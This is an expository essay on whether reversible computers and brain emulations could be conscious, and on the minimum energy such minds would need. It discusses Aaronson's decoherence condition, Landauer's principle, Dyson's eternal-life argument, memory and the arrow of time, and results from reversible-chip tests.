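An emulation that failed the condition would still talk about its experiences as a person does. One reader objected that people's reasons for talking about consciousness would then have nothing to do with whether they are conscious. Aaronson replied that if we could trace an emulation's every remark through its code, we would come to see it as no more conscious than a book. Another reader, Dan Haffey, countered that an emulation, unlike a book, has the same causal structure as the brain it came from. He proposed raising emulations from infancy without mentioning consciousness to them. If they came up with the idea themselves, he argued, that would be evidence that they are conscious as we are. Aaronson agreed that this would weaken his view if the emulations knew they could be copied. He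 guessed that only emulations that believed they were human would talk about consciousness as people do.

### Whether decoherence is ever permanent

The basic laws of quantum mechanics don't guarantee that any decoherence is permanent. Suppose a perfectly reflecting boundary surrounded the solar system, as in anti-de Sitter space, where light travelling outwards eventually returns. Everything inside would evolve reversibly, and after an immense time the scattered information would come back together. Since all decoherence inside the boundary would be reversible, the view implies that nobody there would be conscious.

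Aaronson replies that our universe doesn't seem to be like that. Its expansion appears to be taking it towards de Sitter space, in which light that gets far enough away can never come back. Photons carrying records of what people have done are already on their way to that point of no return. If cosmologists found that our universe was like that after all, he would abandon his proposal rather than conclude that nobody had ever been conscious.

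The reply is consistent, but it makes present experience depend on the distant future. To be certain whether something met the condition, one might have to know whether its decoherence was ever undone, even billions of years later. Aaronson accepts this, and points out that consciousness presumably plays no causal role in the fundamental laws, so the future would not be changing the past. It is still strange that whether a toothache hurts could depend on events that will never affect the tooth, the brain or the person's complaints.

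Some people at the workshop suggested making the condition relative to the observer, and Aaronson has no objection. Aliens who were simulating our universe and could rewind it should then not regard us as conscious, though we should still regard one another as conscious. He agreed that if aliens showed that they could copy, predict and rewind him, and that nobody could do the same to them, an ethical system need not include any concern for him. This makes welfare awkward to measure, because the amount would depend on who was measuring it.

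A reader called wolfgang asked whether an isolated quantum computer would become conscious if it let a single photon escape into space. Aaronson replied that decoherence is not sufficient for consciousness, and that one photon carries away too few qubits to matter. He didn't say how many would be enough. Wolfgang then imagined a mirror that either reflects the escaping photons back into the machine, which restores its isolation, or lets them go, depending on a radioactive decay. Aaronson answered that the machine probably isn't conscious in either case, because someone *could* have restored its isolation. He doesn't think this applies to people, because mirrors around the Earth would leak or disintegrate long before the scattered information came back together, though he invited readers to check this with a calculation.

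Luke Somers, also writing in the comments, described a harder case. Alice is an emulation on a quantum computer, connected to a much larger memory called Alice's Room, which starts full of zeros. Whenever her thinking needs a blank bit, she takes a 0 from the Room and later puts back a bit that may be 0 or 1. Alice's own steps are logically irreversible, although Alice and the Room together evolve reversibly. If she draws a 1 where she needed a 0, her computation goes wrong, so she dies when the Room fills up with used bits. Before that happens, a quantum coin flip decides whether the contents of the Room escape into space or the computer runs Alice and the Room backwards to their starting state.

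Up to the coin flip there is only one series of events, so Somers thinks it makes no sense to say that Alice was conscious in one case and unconscious in the other. He proposes that consciousness requires a system to dump entropy locally, whatever happens to that entropy afterwards. On this view, people in the sealed solar system would be conscious until their own waste heat killed them.

Aaronson's answer about the mirror would also imply that Alice was never conscious, because someone could have reversed her. That avoids the contradiction, but it makes her experience depend on what someone else could have done to her rather than on anything that happened. Somers's version seems more plausible, and it might allow reversible minds to be conscious. Alice's Room is in effect a history record, so if dumping entropy locally is enough, a reversible emulation could be conscious while it runs forwards.

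### Decoherence without erasure, and erasure without decoherence

Aaronson's condition concerns decoherence, which is different from erasing a bit. A chip releases heat when it erases an intermediate result, but no microscopic fluctuation has changed what the chip does. Conversely, a machine with enough blank memory could amplify and record a fluctuation without erasing anything.

A brain certainly decoheres, but whether it satisfies the condition depends on whether its fluctuations can be separated from its thinking, which nobody knows yet. An ordinary chip erases bits and decoheres, but it fails the condition because outsiders can copy the state that determines its behaviour.

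A classical reversible chip would fail for the same reason. It still decoheres, as Bennett's Brownian computer would, and running it backwards clears its memory but not the traces it has left in its surroundings, so its decoherence is as permanent as a laptop's. Replacing gates one at a time therefore causes no difficulty for Aaronson, because a conventional emulation already fails his condition before any Toffoli gates are installed, and installing them doesn't change that.

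On this view, an emulation running on a fault-tolerant quantum computer would not be conscious, because it never decoheres. The computer spreads each qubit of the program over many physical qubits, so that it can detect and correct errors without revealing the program's state. Correcting errors produces entropy, and the computer has to keep erasing the bits in which it records the errors. In that sense, its hardware is irreversible both logically and by decoherence. But Aaronson thinks consciousness can arise only where the quantum and classical levels meet, with fluctuations from one affecting the other, and the fluctuations that the computer removes have no effect on the emulation. The emulation would therefore be unconscious, even though the no-cloning theorem may prevent anyone from copying its state.

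| System | Erases bits? | Decoheres? | Do fluctuations affect its thinking in a way outsiders can't separate? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | yes | yes | unknown | unknown |
| Ordinary chip | yes | yes | no | no |
| Classical reversible chip | no | yes | no | no |
| Fault-tolerant quantum computer | yes, to correct errors | the hardware does, the emulation doesn't | no | no |

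Aaronson is less clear about machines built to meet the condition. He allows that a computer might be conscious if microscopic accidents affected its components much as they affect neurons, making each machine slightly different and impossible to predict without taking it apart. He doesn't discuss whether most of such a machine's logic could be reversible. A mostly reversible emulation could have a few components that amplify fluctuations and feed the results into its thinking. It might meet his condition if nobody could work out the statistics of those components. If they behaved like a random-number generator with known statistics, he would count them as part of the environment, and the emulation would not meet the condition.

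He also uses "irreversible" in more than one sense. When he discusses the ethics of his view, he treats any classical computation as reversible because its owner can restore it from a backup or rewind it, and he argues from this that killing or torturing it might not do lasting harm. But the hardware has still decohered, and restoring the data doesn't stop the traces of the original run from travelling outwards. His argument about classical machines therefore depends mostly on the ability to copy them and very little on decoherence.

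### What the condition would cost in energy

The 2014 talk doesn't include an energy requirement for the condition, but one follows from Landauer's principle. The derivation here is new and assumes a machine that uses reversible logic for everything except recording fluctuations. It also assumes that such a machine could be conscious.

Decoherence alone need not add to the entropy of a bit with a definite value. The energy requirement arises because the fluctuations have to affect the machine's thinking, so the machine must take unpredictable bits into its memory. Copying one into a blank bit has no minimum energy requirement, but the copy then holds a random value and has an entropy of k ln 2.

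The machine can't uncompute this bit as it would a history record, because nothing else in its memory determines the bit's value. It might clear the bit by reversing the original amplification, but then the record would not have been permanent, as the condition requires. A machine with finite memory must therefore eventually reset its old records, dissipating at least kT ln 2 of energy for each. Swapping the full memory for a blank one doesn't avoid this energy requirement, because blank memory is itself a thermodynamic resource that something had to supply.

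If the machine records r independent random bits per second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, its minimum average power over a long time is

P = r × kT ln 2.

The formula doesn't include the number of logical operations. Suppose an emulation performs 10¹⁵ gate operations a second at 300 K. If every gate were a conventional AND gate with random inputs, erasure would require at least 3.4 microwatts. If the gates were ideal reversible ones and the emulation recorded a million random bits a second, the minimum would be 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, about a billion times less. Both rates are invented for illustration. Doubling the number of gate operations a second would double the first minimum without changing the second.

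Making a record larger doesn't raise the minimum either. If a fluctuation sets a thousand bits to the same value, those bits have only two possible states between them, so their total entropy is still k ln 2. The machine can use one bit to return the other 999 to zero reversibly, then reset the last one for kT ln 2. The heat from that reset can also carry the information into space, so in principle the record needs no separate means of escape. If the fluctuations favour one value, the entropy is lower still. A bit that is 1 only one time in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and a machine that compressed its records before resetting them could release proportionately less heat. It would need to know or learn the odds, which Knightian uncertainty makes harder.

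Aaronson requires a conscious system to amplify fluctuations continually but doesn't specify the rate, r, and his reply about the single photon shows only that a few qubits are not enough. If one bit a second were enough, the minimum power at 300 K would be 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ watts, and a joule could power about 10¹³ years of recording. Real amplifiers are far less efficient. By Bennett's figure of about 10¹¹ kT per neuron discharge, a brain that amplified each random bit into a single discharge would use more than 100 billion times the minimum.

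## The view that a conscious being must dissipate because it observes and forgets

Any mind that observes the world takes in bits it couldn't have predicted, whether or not quantum fluctuations influence its thinking. If its memory is finite, it must eventually erase some of them. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman used this to argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999) that conscious life must dissipate energy. They were answering Freeman Dyson, who had claimed twenty years earlier that life could last forever on finite energy.

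### Dyson's slow creatures

Dyson began by asking whether consciousness depends on what a creature is made of or on how it is structured. If consciousness needs flesh and blood, it also needs warmth, and life will end when the fuel runs out. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure, so life could move into materials suited to a cold universe.

Suppose someone copies a creature exactly, except that every energy in the copy is λ times the original, and puts the copy in surroundings λ times as hot. Dyson's scaling hypothesis is that the copy would be alive, have the same experiences, and live λ times as fast. With λ = 1/100, a creature suited to 300 K becomes one suited to 3 K, and a thought that took one second takes 100 seconds. The idea is plausible because the basic equation of quantum mechanics multiplies energy by time, so a hundredth of the energy for a hundred times as long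 produces the same sequence of states.

Clock time is then a poor guide to how much a creature experiences. Dyson replaced it with subjective time,

u = f ∫ T(t) dt,

where T(t) is the creature's temperature at time t and f is 1/300 per kelvin per second. One second at 300 K counts as one "moment of consciousness". He also gave each creature a number, Q, for the entropy it produces per moment. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, or 200 joules per moment. Dividing by the Landauer bound gives 7 × 10²² bits, which Dyson rounded to 10²³.

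The power a creature needs is proportional to QT². One factor of T appears because getting rid of a given amount of entropy takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the other because a colder creature lives more slowly. The energy needed per moment is therefore proportional to the temperature.

Dyson described Q as a measure of the complexity of the molecular structures involved in one act of awareness, but he calculated it from 200 watts, the power output of a whole body. Krauss and Starkman point out that much of that power goes to functions unrelated to thought. The scaling hypothesis also assumes that Q stays constant, because the copy does everything the original did, including anything wasteful. So Dyson's figure doesn't show that a moment of awareness has to produce 10²³ bits of entropy, or any at all.

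A creature can't live forever just by cooling down, because the heat it can radiate falls as T³, faster than the heat it produces. Below a certain temperature, it can't cool itself. Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate, staying awake for a shrinking fraction of the time and continuing to radiate its waste heat while it sleeps. If its temperature falls as 1/tᵖ and the fraction of time awake falls in proportion to the temperature, subjective time accumulates as ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt and energy use as ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt. For 1/3 < p ≤ 1/2, the creature gets infinite subjective time from a finite amount of energy.

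### Why a finite memory must be reset

Krauss and Starkman don't think hibernation would work. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, space has a minimum temperature, and keeping a creature any colder takes more energy than it saves. In any universe, a hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and eventually breaks. These objections rely on the scaling hypothesis, so Krauss and Starkman also consider minds to which the hypothesis doesn't apply because they compute reversibly.

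They accept that a computer can release arbitrarily little heat if it stays in contact with a heat bath and runs slowly enough. But they think that contact can't last, because the expansion of the universe thins out the background radiation so much that a creature would absorb only a finite number of photons over all future time. This limit matters only in the very distant future, but their objection about memory applies much sooner. A civilization can gather only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite, and an organism that interacts with its environment or starts new calculations must reset its registers. They conclude that such an organism can't use less than about kT of energy per computation.

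The premise about memory is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat dissipation for each random bit erased, and a mind can clear much of its memory without erasing anything. The table applies Bennett's results to a mind that observes the world, which Krauss and Starkman don't do.

| What the mind clears | How it can do so | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|
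| Working bits from its own thinking | uncompute them | none |
| A record of something that is still there | compare the record with the original again | none |
| A record of something that has changed or gone | erase it | kT ln 2 per random bit |

Suppose a mind copies a page of a book into blank memory with controlled-NOT gates, and the page stays open in front of it. Each memory bit now equals the corresponding bit on the page. Applying the same gates again flips every 1 in memory back to 0. The mind has then read the page and forgotten it, and neither step has a minimum energy requirement.

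Suppose instead that a mind with room for M bits takes in H bits of information that it couldn't have worked out from what it already knew, and that the things it observed have since changed. If H is larger than M, the mind must erase at least H − M bits, and the minimum energy is

E = (H − M) kT ln 2.

As with recorded fluctuations, the number of thoughts doesn't affect the minimum dissipation. If someone watched a screen of random bits and then forgot them all, the minimum would be the same however hard they had thought about them.

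Krauss and Starkman say that a mind that only moved data back and forth between its registers could in principle run reversibly, and that "an existence, even nirvana, might be possible" without resetting anything. But they don't think it would be sensible to call this life. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "life", but it doesn't show that such a mind would have no experiences.

They also describe this existence as eternal reshuffling of the same data, which makes it sound emptier than it would have to be. A reversible computer with n bits can pass through as many as 2ⁿ states before repeating, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 bits. Most of these states wouldn't correspond to thoughts. Still, a mind with a large store of memories could compose music or prove theorems for an extremely long time without learning anything new about the world. People also have vivid experiences in dreams,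 when they take in very little from their surroundings.

Even if a closed mind has to forget, because each moment of experience must displace the one before, a reversible emulation forgets in this sense when it moves old values into its history record. The need to forget would rule out a reversible mind only if forgetting had to be permanent, and that requirement has nothing to do with finite memory.

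### Dyson's reply about analogue life

Krauss and Starkman have a more general argument that conscious life can't last forever. Whenever a system gives off heat, it ends up in a lower energy state. A finite system doesn't have an infinite series of energy states, so it can't give off heat infinitely many times.

Dyson restates the argument in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001). A finite system has a set of lowest-energy states, separated by an energy gap from all its other states. Once the temperature falls far below the gap, the system can no longer absorb or emit energy. It can store information in its frozen lowest states but can't process it, so by Dyson's definition it is dead. According to NASA's *Life in the Universe*, the abstract of a talk by Dyson, both sides define life as a material system that can acquire, store, process and use information.

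Dyson agrees that the argument works for digital life, which stores information in discrete states, and for anything confined to a fixed volume. He thinks analogue life could escape it. His example is the Black Cloud from Fred Hoyle's novel, a living cloud of dust grains that communicate by electric and magnetic forces. The cloud must expand as it cools, and if its size is L, the volume open to each grain grows as L³. Each grain's kinetic energy falls as 1/L, so the range of momenta open to it shrinks as L⁻³ᐟ² across three dimensions. The number of quantum states per grain is proportional to the product of these two quantities, so it grows as L³ᐟ², and the cloud has no lowest state and no gap.

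Dyson doesn't discuss erasure in his reply, but a growing memory would also reduce the need for it. By his formula, each grain gains 1.5 bits of capacity whenever the cloud doubles in size. A cloud that took in new information no faster than this would never have to erase any. If it grew at a constant speed, though, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, so it would have to take in information more and more slowly. Counting states also doesn't show that the cloud could reliably write to them and read them.

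The reply doesn't help an emulation, which is digital. But Dyson concedes only that digital life can't last forever. This leaves open how much experience it could have per joule before it died.

### Whether memory needs rising entropy

Even a mind that took in nothing new might need to dissipate energy if its memory or sense of time passing depended on dissipation. People remember the past and not the future, although the basic laws of physics are almost the same in both directions of time. Many physicists explain this "psychological arrow of time" by the thermodynamic arrow, the direction in which entropy increases. If this explanation means that every memory must produce entropy, a reversible mind would have no sense of time, and perhaps no experience.

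Stephen Hawking argued in 1994 that total entropy increases when a computer records something in memory, so computers remember in the direction in which entropy increases. The usual reason, according to APS Physics' *Why We Can’t Remember the Future*, is that recording always involves erasing, as when a computer first clears its memory. Schulman (2005) compared how a computer works with the psychological arrow of time and found the parallels strong enough to "leave little room for an independent psychological arrow". He used Landauer's principle to link the computer's arrow to the thermodynamic one.

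Maroney (2007) objects in *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?* that this is circular. Every derivation of Landauer's principle assumes that the computer is in a universe where entropy increases. If one assumes instead that entropy decreases, the same calculation gives the opposite inequality, and resetting a random bit releases *at most* kT ln 2 of heat.

He also shows that any program that can run in our universe could run in one where entropy decreases. For each step of the program, he defines a companion step that leads from the outputs back to the inputs. The companion of a reset, for instance, turns a 0 into a 0 or a 1 at random, in the same proportions as the bits that the reset received. An ordinary machine could carry out these companion steps from last to first. A film of this machine played backwards would show the original program running in its normal order while entropy fell.

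Hawking also argued that in a universe heading for a state of low entropy, a computer's memory would have to become less correlated with its surroundings over time. Maroney replies that this confuses two kinds of correlation. When a computer acquires information, it gains a large-scale correlation that it can use. Entropy rises when correlations between microscopic parts become inaccessible. Either process can occur without the other, and in principle a computer can acquire information without any net change in entropy.

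*On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (Mlodinow and Brun, 2013) defends the link between the two arrows without using Landauer's principle. Its example is a sealed box with two chambers and most of the gas particles on the left. A turnstile in the gap between the chambers moves one position each time a particle passes, so its position records how many particles have crossed so far. Everything in the box is reversible, including the turnstile. But someone who knew the turnstile's final position could subtract its current position to find out how many particles *will* cross, so why doesn't it count as a memory of the future?

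They answer that a memory must be able to record more than one thing. If the particles had started in slightly different positions, the turnstile would still have counted them correctly. But if someone changes the final positions slightly and works backwards, the particles almost never gather on the left, and the history that the turnstile was supposed to record disappears. So the turnstile works as a memory of the future for only one exact arrangement of the particles.

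Mlodinow and Brun therefore think memory must follow the thermodynamic arrow, while Maroney thinks thermodynamics alone can't establish this. They agree that a memory doesn't have to dissipate anything itself (in the box, the arrow comes from the gas), which is what matters for a reversible mind.

Mlodinow and Brun also deny that a memory has to start blank. If it starts in a known state y and the machine XORs the input x into it, XORing the result with y recovers x. This avoids the initial reset, but the machine needs access to y, and a memory in a known state is the same low-entropy resource as a blank one.

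The physicist Carlo Rovelli connects memory more closely to entropy. Rovelli (2020), in *Memory and entropy*, imagines fast-moving balls in a room where cold pendulums hang from the ceiling. Occasionally a ball hits a pendulum and sets it swinging, and until friction stops it, the swing is a trace of the collision. Traces like this form whenever two systems at different temperatures interact only rarely and the colder one is slow to settle down. If a collision transfers energy ΔE from balls at temperature Tₑ to a pendulum at Tₘ, entropy rises by about

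ΔS = ΔE/Tₘ − ΔE/Tₑ,

and the trace can hold at most ΔS/k of information, or ΔS/(k ln 2) in bits. For example, 10⁻²⁰ joules passing from 600 K to 300 K could leave a trace of at most 1.7 bits.

So a one-bit trace requires entropy to rise by at least k ln 2, the same amount that resetting a random bit sends into the surroundings. Rovelli notes that the entropy rises only after the pendulum's energy has dissipated, and by then the trace has gone. Friction resets the pendulum, so the entropy could equally be attributed to forgetting, which may explain why the two amounts agree.

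Rovelli offers his conditions as sufficient for traces to form and says that he isn't trying to characterize memory in general. He goes further in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), saying that forming a trace requires an increase in entropy and that measurements require dissipation. An ideal controlled-NOT gate seems to be a counterexample. When it copies a random bit into a blank one, the entropy of the memory alone rises by k ln 2, as Rovelli's figure requires, but the entropy of the pair doesn't change, because the two bits always match. The gate needn't release any heat, and applying it again undoes the copy. Rovelli is right that memory depends on low entropy in the past, since something had to supply the blank bit, but forming a memory can use up that low entropy without dissipating energy at the time.

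### Metabolism and self-maintenance

Maroney suggests that if information processing doesn't tie experience to rising entropy, biology might. He points out that an ice cube can form or melt in a glass of water almost reversibly if the change is slow enough. An organism, however, stays in a steady state far from equilibrium only while energy flows through it. If thermodynamics explains our sense of time, he thinks the explanation must lie in biochemical structures of this kind and not in the information they process. A computer with the right computational states could then still lack at least one aspect of conscious experience.

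The neuroscientist Anil Seth goes further and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. A living cell does have to dissipate energy to continually repair and rebuild itself. Random damage adds entropy to the cell, which the cell has to export, much as a computer that corrects errors has to erase its records of them. But dissipation isn't what makes something alive, since a kettle gives off about ten times as much heat as a person and doesn't repair or rebuild itself.

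The minimum dissipation for self-maintenance also depends on how quickly damage builds up, not on how many thoughts occur. An artificial organism that repaired its own body but thought with reversible logic would have to metabolize to stay alive, but extra thinking would add no minimum energy requirement. Seth might not accept that it was conscious, because he doubts that what a brain does can be separated from what it is made of. That objection would apply equally to one that thought with ordinary, heat-producing chips.

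The philosopher Wanja Wiese argues that causal structure could distinguish a conscious system from one that only simulates consciousness. He starts from Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how self-organizing systems persist, and argues that such systems have a kind of causal flow that conventional computers lack. A reversible computer with a conventional design would presumably fail this test, but so would a laptop, and dissipating more heat would not change the result for either.

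Some researchers connect consciousness with "mortal computation", Geoffrey Hinton's term for computation tied to the particular hardware that performs it, so that whatever the machine has learned is lost when the hardware fails. Dissipation matters even less to this view, since Hinton proposed such machines partly because they could use much less energy than digital ones. An ordinary reversible computer wouldn't perform mortal computation, because an engineer could copy its program and data to another machine.

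## How little energy a reversible computer could use

A reversible computer avoids the Landauer bound, but it still has to move charges or molecules, and moving them at a useful speed releases heat. Fredkin and Toffoli described an ideal computer made of billiard balls that bounce off one another without friction and so use no energy. Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, cites Bennett's finding that the balls would leave their intended paths within about a hundred collisions, because even the gravity of turbulent gas in nearby stars would disturb them. Practical designs accept some friction and run slowly to reduce it.

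### Why faster steps release more heat

A chip represents a 1 by charging a wire to a voltage V. If the wire has capacitance C and the chip connects it suddenly to the full supply voltage, the rush of current turns ½CV² of energy into heat. An "adiabatic" circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so the wire's voltage almost keeps up. Over a ramp lasting a time t, the current is CV/t. A current I flowing through a resistance R loses I²R of power, so the heat from the whole ramp is

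E = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC. A ramp 1,000 times slower needs a current 1,000 times smaller. The circuit then loses a million times less power, but for 1,000 times as long, so each operation produces a thousandth of the heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, describes the tradeoff between speed and energy as roughly one for one.

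To recover the energy, the circuit must later lower the voltage just as gradually. It can do this only if some other part of the machine still holds the information needed to determine whether the wire is charged, so the logic must be reversible too.

To use round numbers, suppose a wire has a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads, a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a signal of 1 volt. Charging it suddenly loses 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 170,000 times the Landauer bound at 300 K. Ramping the voltage up over one nanosecond loses 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 3,500 times the bound. Ramping it up over ten microseconds loses 10⁻²¹ joules, about a third of the bound.

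Running circuits slowly doesn't have to reduce total computing. A thousand circuits at a thousandth of the speed do as much work as one fast circuit and release a thousandth of the heat, if the work can be split between them. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* gives this as the reason that reversible chips might suit AI. They might also suit brain emulation, because neurons work in parallel and take about a millisecond to fire, a million times longer than a typical chip's clock cycle.

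### A general limit on speed

The formula for a wire applies only to electronics, but Earley proved a similar limit for any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings. Her proof assumes that an operator can manipulate the computer in any way at any time but can't control the environment. It also assumes that the environment settles so quickly after each contact that the operator can't use the traces left there to undo errors. Thermal noise keeps causing errors in the computer's state, so the operator has to correct them regularly and remove the entropy they add.

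The more states the computer could have ended up in, the more entropy an error adds. A computer with more parts can calculate faster, but it also has more noise and more wrong states it could end up in. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can move from one distinct state to another. Earley combines these facts to show that, for a machine of a given energy, the entropy produced per second must be at least proportional to the square of the number of operations per second. The minimum entropy per operation is therefore proportional to speed.

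The proof covers both weak and strong contact with the environment. If contact is weak, the chance of an error grows at first as the square of the time since the last check. Checking twice as often then halves the number of errors per second, up to a limit set by the machine's energy. If contact is strong, the chance of an error grows in direct proportion to time and frequent checks don't help, so the best design divides the computer into as many small, separately corrected parts as possible. The relationship between heat and speed is the same in both cases. Earley thinks real machines will probably always have strong contact, because their parts are in thermal contact with one another.

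Earley assumes that noise is equally likely to send the machine into any of its valid states. This seems too pessimistic for ordinary memory, because engineers normally put an energy barrier between 0 and 1 so that small disturbances can't flip a bit. Her proof also gives only a minimum. In the strong case, the entropy that noise adds each second depends on the machine's size and temperature, not on how fast it calculates, so slowing an existing machine won't necessarily bring it close to that minimum.

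Reversible computers gain more from being large than conventional ones do, because heat has to leave through the surface, which grows more slowly than the volume. By Earley's formulas, making a spherical computer 100 times wider lets a conventional design do 10,000 times as many operations per second and a reversible one 100,000 times as many, although each part of the reversible computer then runs at a tenth of the speed.

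### Norton's objection to Brownian computers

Random jostling moves Bennett's Brownian computer back and forth along its chain of states, and the machine can run on very little energy per step. Earley models one as a chemical reaction in which each forward step turns a fuel molecule into a spent one and each backward step does the opposite. Suppose 505 of every 1,000 reactions go forward and 495 go backward. The machine then advances a net ten steps, and each net step uses kT ln(505/495), or about 0.02 kT, which is 3 per cent of the Landauer bound. Halving the imbalance halves both the speed and the energy per net step.

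John Norton argues in *Brownian Computation Is Thermodynamically Irreversible* (2013) that Brownian computers are not thermodynamically reversible. The machine starts in the first of its N states and, with no force pushing it forward, wanders until it is equally likely to be in any of them. Its entropy rises by k ln N, as a gas gains entropy when it expands freely into an empty box. Adding a force, or an energy trap that holds the machine at the end, produces more entropy.

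Norton is right about this, but the entropy he identifies is small. For a calculation of 10¹⁵ steps, k ln N is equivalent to erasing about 50 bits over the entire calculation. Strasberg, Cerrillo and colleagues (2015) reached a similar result in *Thermodynamics of Stochastic Turing Machines*. In their model, the rate of entropy production can be arbitrarily low, and the total grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps.

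The more serious problem is time, because an undriven machine needs about N² random moves to get N steps ahead, or 10³⁰ moves in this example. A weak force makes it much faster but adds a little heat at every step, and this heat again falls in proportion to speed. Norton's argument shows that a Brownian computer can't be perfectly reversible, but it doesn't set a minimum heat per step. It also doesn't apply directly to chips in which a clock moves every gate through its cycle, because they don't move back and forth at random between steps, though something still has to drive the clock.

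### Clearing the history record with few checkpoints

Clearing the history record after each segment of a calculation saves memory, but a very long calculation can still fill the machine's memory. In *Time/Space Trade-Offs for Reversible Computation* (1989), Bennett reduced the memory needed further by repeating some segments. The machine saves a full copy of its working state, called a checkpoint, at the end of a segment. To clear a checkpoint, it reruns the segment from the previous checkpoint, uses the result to return the saved copy to blank, and then uncomputes the rerun.

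The table shows the procedure for four segments. Each run of a segment either makes or clears the checkpoint at its end.

| Run | Action | Checkpoints held afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | make 1 | 1 |
| 2 | make 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | clear 1 | 2 |
| 4 | make 3 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | make 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | clear 3 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | make 1 again | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | clear 2 | 1, 4 |
| 9 | clear 1 | 4 |

Run 7 is necessary because the machine needs checkpoint 1 to clear checkpoint 2, and it has already cleared checkpoint 1. The first three runs cover the first half of the calculation, the next three cover the second half, and the last three undo the first half. To handle eight segments, the machine treats each group of four as a half and applies the same pattern. Each extra level doubles the number of segments and triples the number of runs. With n levels, the machine therefore covers 2ⁿ segments in 3ⁿ runs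 and holds at most n + 1 checkpoints at once.

With ten levels, 1,024 segments take 59,049 runs, or about 58 per segment, but the machine never holds more than 11 checkpoints. Larger groups need fewer runs but more memory. Each row below covers the same 1,024 segments.

| Segments or groups combined at each level | Levels | Runs | Most checkpoints held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 59,049 | 11 |
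| 4 | 5 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 32 | 2 | 3,969 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 2,047 | 1,024 |

The extra runs erase nothing, but they still release heat because every operation does. If the machine keeps the same speed per operation, the ten-level method takes 58 times as long as a single pass and releases 58 times as much heat. To release only as much heat as a single pass, the machine would have to run each operation 58 times more slowly, and the job would then take about 3,300 times as long. The ten-level method also runs the first segment 1,024 times and the last only once, so a mind running this way would go through its earliest thoughts again and again.

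### What test chips have achieved

Engineers have known how to build adiabatic circuits since the 1990s. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything large enough to sell. DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, mainly blames the power supply. A reversible chip draws about as much power from its supply as a conventional one and then returns most of it. The supply has to store and release that energy every cycle, usually with an inductor, and ordinary inductors lose too much of it.

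He proposes a superconducting inductor as a remedy, which he has assessed by calculation. He estimates that one layer could power a reversible version of Horse Ridge, a control chip for quantum computers that runs at 4 K and uses at most 165 milliwatts. A high-end AI chip would need hundreds of layers.

The best-known recent chip is Vaire's Ice River, which has both reversible logic and an energy-recycling power supply on the chip. In a test in August 2025, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. DeBenedictis says in the article that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

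Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures performance by a recovery factor, the energy in the logic signals divided by the energy lost per cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and a chip with a factor of R recovers a fraction 1 − 1/R of its signal energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes a report in EE Times, gives the company's figures as 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder circuit, equivalent to recovering 44 and 29 per cent of the signal energy. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. The adder's figure is consistent with the saving reported in Science News, but both come from the company, and Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified Vaire's early results.

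These factors are far smaller than the one needed to reach the Landauer bound. The wire in the earlier example loses 170,000 times the bound when it charges suddenly. Cutting that loss by a factor of 1.41 would still leave it at about 120,000 times the bound. Ice River was a first attempt, though. Earley told eeNews Europe that her team had concentrated on the power supply and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would focus on the logic. The news list on Vaire's website runs to September 2026 and includes no results from a second chip.

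Better power supplies won't remove every loss. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulates one common type of adiabatic circuit and finds three losses caused by its design. One depends on the threshold voltage at which the transistors switch on, another comes from charging the output unnecessarily, and the third is related to the complexity of the gate's logic. Frank, who now works at Vaire, says most published "adiabatic" designs are not fully adiabatic and therefore waste energy.

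### What slowing down can't fix

Running slowly reduces the heat from resistance, but it leaves some costs unchanged and makes others worse.

| Source of heat | Heat per operation as the machine slows down |
|---|---|
| Resistance or friction | falls in proportion to speed |
| Switching losses built into the circuit | levels off above zero |
| Input and output | depends on the data exchanged, not on speed |
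| Leakage | rises, because each operation takes longer |
| Correcting errors from constant noise | rises, because more noise enters during each operation |

Correcting errors requires erasing bits even when the logic erases nothing. Gidney (2017), in *Reversible Computation isn't Free*, explains that the minimum heat from error correction depends on how much noise enters the machine, not on how many operations it performs. If noise enters at a constant rate, running the machine ten times more slowly multiplies this minimum heat per operation by ten.

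A classical machine can use very little energy to correct errors. If an energy barrier of 100 kT protects a stored bit, the chance that a random thermal jolt will flip it is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Quantum states are much more delicate, so a quantum computer must correct errors constantly.

Gidney also points out that loading new data means overwriting old data, and reading out an answer means amplifying it. Both use energy, but the amount per operation is negligible in a long calculation with little input or output. It matters more for a mind that keeps observing the world, because its memory is finite and it must eventually erase what it can't uncompute.

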